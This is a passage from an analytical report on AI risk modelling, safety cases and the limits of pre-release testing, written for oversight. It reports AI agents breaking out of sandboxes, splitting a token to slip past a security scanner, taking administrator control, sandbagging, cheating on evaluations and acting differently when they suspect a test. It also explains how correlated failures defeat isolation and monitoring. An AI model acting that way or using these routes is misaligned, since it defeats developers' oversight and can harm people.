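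Safety engineers would first ask whether they could remove the hazard, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Here, the developer might keep the weights on a separate network that the agents cannot reach. If the developer can't remove a hazard, it reduces the risk, and a named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method with six steps. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the supporting software and human reviewers. It replaces a vague promise that nothing catastrophic will happen with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the weights leaving the server. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who can retrain the model will obey the terms of service. Next, it divides the system into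 small parts, such as one agent and its monitor, and checks whether any part alone could cause one of these outcomes. Finally, it checks whether the parts could cause one together, for example through an error that spreads from one agent to another.

### Why two barriers may be worth little more than one

Engineers use several kinds of diagram to trace a pathway. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how these could apply to AI.

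A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards to its causes. For an escaped copy, the top of the tree would have an AND gate, because the agent has to get past both isolation and monitoring. Isolation would have an OR gate beneath it, because either a wrong setting or an unknown software flaw would be enough to defeat it. Engineers then look for the smallest combinations of failures that could produce the outcome. If a stolen administrator password could disable both barriers, the tree would show that this one failure is enough for a copy to escape.

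An event tree works forwards from an event, such as an attempt to send out the weights, and splits at each barrier according to whether the barrier works. Nuclear engineers often use an event tree for the sequence of events together with fault trees to estimate how often each barrier fails.

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a million agents a year, and one run in 100,000 includes an attempt to send out the model's weights. That makes ten attempts a year. Isolation and monitoring each fail one time in ten.

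| | If the barriers fail independently | If monitoring fails in half the cases where isolation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts that get past isolation | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts that also get past monitoring | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average time between escapes | 10 years | 2 years |

The developer could easily miss this difference if it tested monitoring separately. Monitoring might fail in 50% of the cases where isolation fails and about 5.6% of the others, but still fail in only 10% of cases overall.

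A Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link events that affect each other's probability and numbers give the strength of each effect, can represent the reason for the connection. Suppose the agent first obtains administrator rights in one attempt out of 20, and these let it switch off both barriers. This route alone would produce 0.5 escapes a year. The developer would then gain far more from protecting the administrator account than from building a better monitor. The danger is realistic, since OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service in July 2026.

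The developer therefore has to show that its barriers are independent. In a proposed rule on aircraft safety, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defined a "single failure" to include any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent. By that standard, the developer in the example has only one barrier until it proves that the two are independent, and should expect one escape a year. To prove this, it could have a red team start inside a network whose isolation has already failed, or check whether both barriers rely on the same password, server or software update.

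Most current models of AI risk simply assume independence and rarely justify it, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. Checking every connection soon becomes a lot of work. A model with *n* uncertain quantities has

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

pairs that might be related, so five quantities make ten pairs and ten quantities make 45.

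### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who can't walk, is in prison, or is firmly committed to obeying the law. In their terms, a developer can similarly argue inability (the model cannot cause the harm), control (safeguards would stop it) or trustworthiness (the model can be trusted not to try).

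For an inability argument, a red team works out how the model might cause the harm if it had no restrictions. It then designs safe tasks that the model would have to be able to do before it could cause that harm. For example, opening an account on an online marketplace for small jobs could stand in for earning a living on the internet. The developer trains the model to do these tasks, because prompting alone may not reveal everything it can do. If the model still fails by a wide margin, the argument can be very strong.

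But an inability argument fails once a model gains the ability in question. Clymer and colleagues expect that an AI system able to do half of the intellectual work in a large economy could probably also support itself online. The incidents of 2026 already rule out the claim that leading models cannot break into outside systems. A developer might still argue that a model could not stay hidden for long, since METR found agents much weaker at stealth than at programming.

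In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model will try its best to cause harm and shows that the model would fail. The developer must also keep the weights secure, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the safeguards. The red team has some advantages over the model, including knowing the defences and being able to try again after each failure. The argument fails if the model becomes capable enough to think of plans that the red team cannot, or to find a way past the best practical safeguards. Monitoring also becomes harder once the model does work that people cannot easily check.

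A developer who makes a trustworthiness argument accepts that the model could cause the harm, and has to show that it behaves well in a wide range of situations and will continue to do so after release. A rare input might trigger behaviour that no test revealed, and a scheming model would behave well until it had a real opportunity to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues think that a cautious argument of this kind for advanced AI will probably need fundamental research advances.

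They also describe a fourth argument, deference, in which the developer relies on an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. The difficulty remains, because the developer must first show that the adviser is trustworthy. None of the 16 example arguments they rate gets top marks for all three of strength, being usable soon and working with very capable systems.

The table matches these arguments to the five accident pathways compared earlier. The matches are judgements.

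| Pathway | Most suitable argument | What could defeat it as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction in a critical system | Control, through limits and working backups | Operators trust the system with more and let the backups decay |
| Harm across many systems | Control, through barriers between systems | Companies connect more agents and delegate more to them |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | Control, then trustworthiness once the agent needs wide access | The agent finds more ways out |
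| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Control, then trustworthiness | Reviewers can no longer judge the model's work |
| Autonomous operation outside control | Inability, then control | The model can pay for or steal computing power |

Showing that a model lacks advanced capabilities is weak evidence that it won't malfunction, because weak models can malfunction too. The agent in the cloud outage only needed to be able to write and change code. A more capable model might make fewer such errors, so greater capability can reduce this risk as well as increase it.

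### When is it enough to catch the model afterwards?

A monitor that catches only 5% of harmful acts sounds nearly useless. But suppose a misaligned model has to do slightly poor work on 100 safety projects to have much effect. If the monitor catches each act with probability *d*, its chance of catching at least one of *n* acts is

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *d* at 5% and *n* at 100, the chance of catching at least one act is 99.4%, and the first catch comes on average at the 20th act. Detection may then be good enough, as long as 20 pieces of poor work do little damage and the developer can find and redo them. This is one reason it matters how often a model would have to act, which Anthropic estimates for each of its sabotage pathways.

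A model that sends out its weights needs to succeed only once. An alarm an hour later might help investigators look for the copy, but it would not undo the transfer. The developer therefore has to show that it would stop the transfer before completion, for example by holding every large transfer until a person approves it. When an act is irreversible, the developer needs evidence of prevention, and a monitor's record of finding problems in last week's logs does not provide it.

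The 99.4% figure also assumes that the monitor's chance of catching each act is independent of whether it caught the others. A monitor may miss every act for the same reason, in which case 100 acts give it little more than one chance. For example, Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly misled Anthropic's monitor.

Releasing a model in steps can likewise catch some failures and miss others. Clymer and colleagues point out that if models misbehave independently, a developer that expands use gradually can notice the rate of misbehavior rising before several failures coincide. There may be no warning if many copies misbehave together, either because similar training gave them the same blind spot or because they were all waiting for the same opportunity.

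### What nuclear power and aviation require

Nuclear regulators set limits on probability. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) reports that American operators must show that the annual chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 and that of a large release of radioactivity is below 1 in a million. Together, the two limits also determine how reliable the barriers that contain the radioactivity must be. If core damage happened as often as the first limit allows, those barriers could fail no more than once in 100 cases of core damage.

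Touzet and colleagues describe how regulators use probabilities but also set requirements that a plant either passes or fails. For example, an operator must show that emergency cooling would protect the core after a sudden loss of coolant, even if the worst single failure in the safety systems happened at the same time. The operator cannot avoid this requirement by arguing that such a combination is rare.

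Aviation uses the same mixture. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it is not expected during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Its rule on aircraft wiring, *System safety*, requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. A manufacturer therefore cannot justify leaving out a backup by showing that one part is extremely reliable.

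With independent barriers, the developer in the example expects 0.1 escapes in a million runs, or one in 10 million. If each run lasted an hour, that rate would be 100 times the aviation limit. The comparison is rough, since an escaped model might do no harm, but it gives an idea of how demanding other industries are.

AI developers could adopt both kinds of requirement. A regulator might limit the expected number of escapes to 0.01 a year and also require that no single password, setting or software flaw could let the weights out. An important advantage of the second rule is that an examiner can check it without knowing how often agents will try to escape. Nobody can estimate that rate well at present, and ordinary tests measure such rare events poorly.

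Touzet and colleagues go further, arguing that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They call for research into AI systems that developers could prove to be safe, but acknowledge that this is impossible with current models. Developers cannot check a model's parts one by one, the way engineers check an engine's. Nobody can list all the accidents a general-purpose system might cause, and a model may find a way around a rule that seemed clear.

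Neither nuclear power nor aviation reduces the probability of an accident to zero. Their fixed requirements guarantee only that a plant or aircraft will survive certain failures. But some useful fixed requirements for AI don't depend on understanding the model, because they apply to the network, the passwords and the place where the weights are stored. The US Navy set a precedent by not accepting probability estimates, which nobody can verify, as evidence when it certifies that a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. It wants observations, measurements and tests instead.

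### How much remaining risk is tolerable?

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. A capability threshold sets the level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern the harm itself. A limit set in advance also stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.

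They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. In the example, the regulator allows 0.01 escapes a year. With ten attempts a year, the barriers together must fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts. The developer might meet this target with three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten, as long as the agents cannot get administrator rights. So the ability to get those rights would be a sensible capability threshold, and the developer would need better protection before using a model with that ability.

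Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. The event tree supports their caution, because with the same two barriers the expected number of escapes is 0.1, 0.5 or 1 a year, depending only on how correlated the barriers' failures are. If the limit were 0.2, the developer could pass by choosing the assumption that gives 0.1.

Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period a developer wants to run a system, and they recommend lower limits for worse harms. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set these limits, because the public bears much of the risk.

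British regulators often use a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the nuclear industry, they consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under ALARP, an operator whose risk falls between these limits has to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call the principle vague and say that it can discourage innovation.

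Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected $50 million in damage a year. A developer would have to buy it for $60 million a year, because that is only slightly more than the benefit, but could reasonably refuse to pay $1 billion. If the possible damage were $100 trillion, the same safeguard would be worth $5 billion a year, and the developer would have to buy it even for $1 billion.

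The calculation fails when the loss is infinite. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite. They suggest using ALARP, which allows an operator to stop when further measures cost too much. But ALARP compares the cost of a safeguard with its benefit, and any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss has an infinite benefit, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

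ALARP is therefore a reasonable guide for outages and other losses that people can value in money. For permanent loss of control, a regulator would do better to combine a maximum probability with fixed requirements. The developer could still compare safeguards by how much each reduces the probability per dollar, which doesn't require putting a price on humanity's future.

### Critics of safety cases

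A developer would normally present all this evidence in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues justify safety cases partly by their use in six British industries. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York reply that AI researchers use the term without adopting much of the practice.

The main complaint of Feakins and colleagues is that AI researchers have mostly written arguments about whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin to design a system and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development as well as the tests at the end. They fear "paper safety", in which a document serves only to approve a decision that managers have already made.

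The criticism is fair for the period before deployment. Anthropic, for example, now considers its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 a mistake. A safety case that began during training would have had to record the reasons for that choice. The criticism is weaker for the period after deployment, because Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to withdraw approval if it doesn't.

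Touzet and colleagues object to using a safety case in place of a risk model. Someone writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to argue convincingly that a system is safe, and may never explore some of the ways it could fail. They may also replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one. For the escaped copy, a developer might replace "no agent can get the weights out" with "our red team could not get the weights out in two weeks". The second claim is useful evidence, but it doesn't cover routes the red team didn't think of. Touzet and colleagues would have the developer map the possible accidents first, then use the results as evidence in the safety case.

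Clymer and colleagues suggest a different remedy, a "risk case" in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. Regulators would hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues point out that the British Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history doesn't show that an opposing argument would fail for AI. Outside reviewers found gaps in DeepMind's safety case, which suggests that someone should be checking safety cases for gaps.

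A person can also approve a sound safety case without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be enough evidence that its authors understood the system. That may no longer be true when companies work under time pressure and AI writes some of the documents. The researchers propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if something changed, and say what they don't understand. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers.

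### What risk modellers still disagree about

The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues supports the view that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. The support is not fully independent, because Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray co-wrote both that paper and the one by Touzet and colleagues. The workshop paper mainly covers deliberate misuse and part of the loss-of-control problem, but most of its open questions also apply to accidents.

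Experts have not agreed whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or another method suits AI best. When two groups use different methods for the same danger, their results are hard to compare. Experts also disagree about how much detail to include. A detailed model can represent more of the connections between failures, but it needs data that often don't exist, and its precise results may give false confidence.

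Incomplete coverage is a particular problem for thresholds. Suppose the developer in the example identifies two routes out of its network and expects 0.004 escapes a year through each. It would report a total of 0.008 and meet the limit of 0.01. If it had missed three more routes with the same expected rate, the true total would be 0.02. Participants warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk in this way, while a regulator needs an upper bound to decide whether a system is safe enough.

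An incomplete model can still help a developer choose between safeguards. Models with different assumptions might give very different estimates of the total risk but all show that protecting the administrator account helps more than improving the monitor. The participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models, both for this reason and because different decisions call for different kinds of model.

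Researchers can test parts of a threat model even though there are no past AI catastrophes to check the whole model against. For example, they can run an experiment on one step of a pathway and compare the result with the model's estimate. They can also vary each assumption to see which ones change the estimate most. Participants wanted developers to keep a list of their assumptions and revise the threat model when evidence undermines one of them, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

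Some participants thought developers should build at least the basic risk models, since they know their systems best, and that outsiders should be able to challenge those models with independent information. An organisation that helps a developer build its model should not audit that model later. Participants also disagreed about who should supply the probabilities. Few people know enough about both AI and the industry in question, and good general forecasters may lack the technical knowledge. Language models can imitate a panel of experts cheaply, and some of their estimates have closely matched those of human experts. But an AI system would be estimating the danger of systems much like itself, and its errors might be hardest to notice where there is the least experience to check them against.

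## Can tests before release detect the dangers in question?

Developers and outside evaluators test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards around it work. A good result on one of these provides little evidence about the others.

A capability test might ask a model to break into a practice network or earn money online. Such tests supply the evidence for an inability argument, so they are most useful for judging whether a model could operate outside anyone's control and much less useful for detecting malfunctions. They can also underestimate a model, for example if it deliberately underperforms, which O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* calls "sandbagging". Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised the possibility that a misaligned model might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic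 flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

A propensity test gives a model the chance to do something wrong and records whether it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents get around explicit refusals, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests are well suited to detecting the reckless pursuit of a task, and the last is also relevant to harm across many systems. They work less well for sabotage, because a model with a hidden aim has a reason to pass. The equivalent for malfunctions is a reliability test in the setting where the model will be used, such as counting how often it misreads one hospital's records.

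Safeguard tests are designed on the assumption that the model might misbehave, so they are especially relevant to sabotage and escape. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

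### How much do 3,000 clean trials prove?

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000, this comes to about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple approximation for the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

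*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. It could also be zero, and the trials cannot show which.

In the earlier example, one agent run in 100,000 included an attempt to send out the model's weights. To show that the rate was no higher than that, a developer would need 300,000 trials with no such attempt. With only 3,000 trials, it would have about a 3% chance of seeing at least one.

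Small tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. If that was the true rate, the chance of not seeing the behaviour in any of the 43 runs was about 1 in 24,000.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. If graders catch only half of them, the bound after 3,000 trials with no detected failures rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Companies increasingly use AI models as graders. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has warned that these models may overlook harmful material or favour models from their own developer.

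Repeated trials may not be independent. Suppose a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails. The 3,000 trials then provide no more information than 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

A developer can often pay for more trials, but no number of trials will reveal a failure that happens only in situations the tests leave out.

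OpenAI ran into this problem when staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff told the model to post the results of one task only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the task's public instructions, which said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked the post. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox that let it post. On another task, a security scanner blocked the model after spotting a login token in its code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the code ran.

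OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that checks a whole sequence of actions rather than each action separately.

Long tasks can make a small failure rate much more serious. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, it will do so at least once in about 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Yet 3,000 single-step tests with no harmful action could not rule out that rate.

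Outside evaluators are cautious for similar reasons. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make a test's results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more when evaluators test a whole system instead of one model, and more still when they test several agents.

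Evaluators also have little time to build realistic tests. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for one model and got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### When the model suspects a test

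Evaluation awareness occurs when a model identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. It weakens a test if the model would otherwise have acted differently.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for OpenAI's o3 after this training. But the training also made models mention more often that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* explains that covert actions increased when researchers removed such thoughts from a model's reasoning and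 decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it does in real use. In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

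This may be because the models misjudged what the test was for. They respected warnings 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured this, but only 23% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and they studied just six models. Still, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its failure rate did not match the real one.

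AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though it may not have believed this or acted on it. Anthropic has a narrower measure, which uses tools that examine a model's internal activity to find cases where awareness of being evaluated shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

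Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, but it suspects a test in 96% of them and behaves differently when it does. Only the other 120 trials are evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing. The 3/*n* upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is then 2.5% instead of 0.1%, which allows up to 25,000 failures in a million uses.

The problem will probably get worse. OpenAI warns that a test environment which seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

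### A large fall in sandbox escapes

Anthropic's results from November 2026 look much more encouraging. Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

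| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Chance cannot explain a fall from 39% to 3.1% over so many scenarios. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is only about four scenarios, which is too small to mean much. Mythos 5.2 still went outside the sandbox more than 50 times. Since Anthropic designed the scenarios to elicit this behavior, ordinary work should produce a lower rate if the models behave the same way there.

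It is hard to tell whether tests would detect these dangers, because Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios overall. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would have been the same without it. But if the model was suspicious in 96% of scenarios and never escaped in those, it must have escaped in about 78% of the rest, twice Mythos 5's overall rate. This is only an illustration, since AISI's 96% figure comes from a different test.

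Tests could also overstate the danger. A model that is reckless because it thinks nothing is real might be more careful in real work, if it recognised the work as real. Mythos 5, however, attacked real systems after persuading itself that they were simulated.

The fall is therefore good evidence that the newer models respond differently to an obvious temptation in this kind of test. As with the Siren results, it doesn't show how much of the change comes from better training, and it is even weaker evidence against sabotage.

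According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommended in a paper published on November 13, 2026, that observational tests, which record how a model behaves, be distinguished from causal tests, which check whether a particular change made a difference. The sandbox figures are observational. A causal test could run the same scenarios with the model's suspicion added or removed, as OpenAI and Apollo did in 2025.

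Anthropic acknowledges that current tests are weak, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Scores can change with details such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. Many of the examples in Anthropic's paper concern misuse, such as a user who slowly coaxes a model into helping with a romance scam, but one recommendation applies equally well to accidents. Anthropic would fail a model for one bad response anywhere in a conversation, and examiners could judge an agent's whole run in the same way.

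### Imperfect tests still find faults

Testing is still useful, because a failed test can reveal a real fault even when a pass would prove little. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models 475 times each and caught all five cheating. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the behaviour has more to do with how developers train their models than with capability. Asking the models whether they had cheated was a poor check, because they admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time.

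AISI's investigation of its own incident gives developers good reason not to dismiss such failures on the grounds that the model knew it was only a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the point at which Mythos 5 attacked real people. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether the attack would do harm. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said real people would suffer. Rewriting the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation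 in its reasoning.

In Anthropic's reruns of a different incident, one explicit line about the live internet made Mythos 5 abandon its route every time. Given this contrast, relying on one version of a scenario is risky.

Tests can also give some reassurance. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve some long-term goal. But in its audit of Mythos 5 before release, Anthropic noted occasional reckless actions and did not foresee the incidents of 2026. A serious failure is a good reason to hold a model back, but passing is not enough to justify releasing one with dangerous access.

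### Making the tests more informative

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. For coding tasks, another model imitates the software's responses, using a snapshot of the original files. OpenAI admits that inconsistencies in these imitations can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. The company also gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. These agents change the task each time in response to what the model does. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data.

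Replaying past incidents takes less guesswork about what might go wrong. After its long-running model broke out, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. A replay is a good test of whether a developer has fixed a known problem, but the next accident may start differently.

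Access to a company's internal records would make examiners less dependent on how a model behaves when it suspects a test, because an aim that the model conceals in a test might still leave traces in the training records. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo, is sending a team of six for four months. The team will investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it.

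In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Assessors' ability to check repairs also matters. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

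Monitoring after release provides far more trials than any test. If a million independent uses passed without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to three in a million, provided that the monitors caught every failure and future use was similar. But monitors do miss things. Anthropic's first search for its 2026 incidents overlooked a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which the company found only while assembling records for METR. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

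Monitoring of this kind works for failures that a developer can stop and correct. It comes too late if the model has already copied itself elsewhere, so the developer has to test the model's isolation first.

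## How well have developers' safety arguments stood up?

When tests cannot settle whether a model is safe, its developer has to build an argument from several kinds of imperfect evidence. Anthropic published four such arguments between October 2025 and August 2026, and later events have tested some of their claims.

### From "very low" to "low"

The table shows how Anthropic rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe.

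| Date | Most capable models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which only Anthropic's staff use | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models. Anthropic then promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" judgements of what each model could do. This was sensible, because a safety argument is useful even when people disagree about exactly how capable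 a model is.

In April, Anthropic warned that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep the risk low. Four months later it raised its risk rating, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz explains that the company's individual claims still pointed to "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. He adds that the overall rating could not have been lower anyway, because Anthropic separately rated the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model as "low", and the overall risk must be at least as high as any risk it includes.

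The ratings are words, not probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk had doubled or risen tenfold.

### How the August argument works

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic treats the risk as the product of three quantities:

*P* × *H* × *U*,

where *P* is the chance that the misalignment exists, *H* is the harm to expect if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. The company separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it doesn't. It then divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would appear in a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in narrow ones.

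The table lists Anthropic's main claims. Its last column is a judgement of what would happen to each claim if models turned out to be good at hiding.

| Claim | Main support | If models can hide what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | They do badly in tests of hiding | The claim is false |
| Known misalignment does little expected harm | Observed misbehaviour mostly serves the assigned task | Anthropic may have seen only the clumsy cases |
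| Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments and alignment tests | All three could look clean anyway |
| Severe context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Similar evidence, with less confidence | The claim has little left to support it |
| Safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm | A model would have to act repeatedly, and monitors would notice | The model could avoid the monitors |

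Anthropic defines covert abilities as a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. In its tests, models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave. Mowshowitz doubts the value of this evidence, because a model with strong covert abilities might hide them in a test, but he thinks Anthropic is probably right that these abilities are weak for now.

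Anthropic's definition of covert abilities covers only deliberate deception. Claude Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, though nothing suggests that this was deliberate. A model could therefore have no covert abilities by this definition and still get past a monitor that relies on what the model writes.

Anthropic gives four reasons to think that severe pervasive misalignment is absent from its current models: earlier models didn't have it, models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave did so in obvious ways, the current models' training probably didn't produce it, and the alignment assessment didn't find it. Anthropic judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the reasons this way is legitimate if they would fail independently, but all four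 depend partly on misaligned models behaving in ways that somebody would notice.

### What if the claim about covert abilities is wrong?

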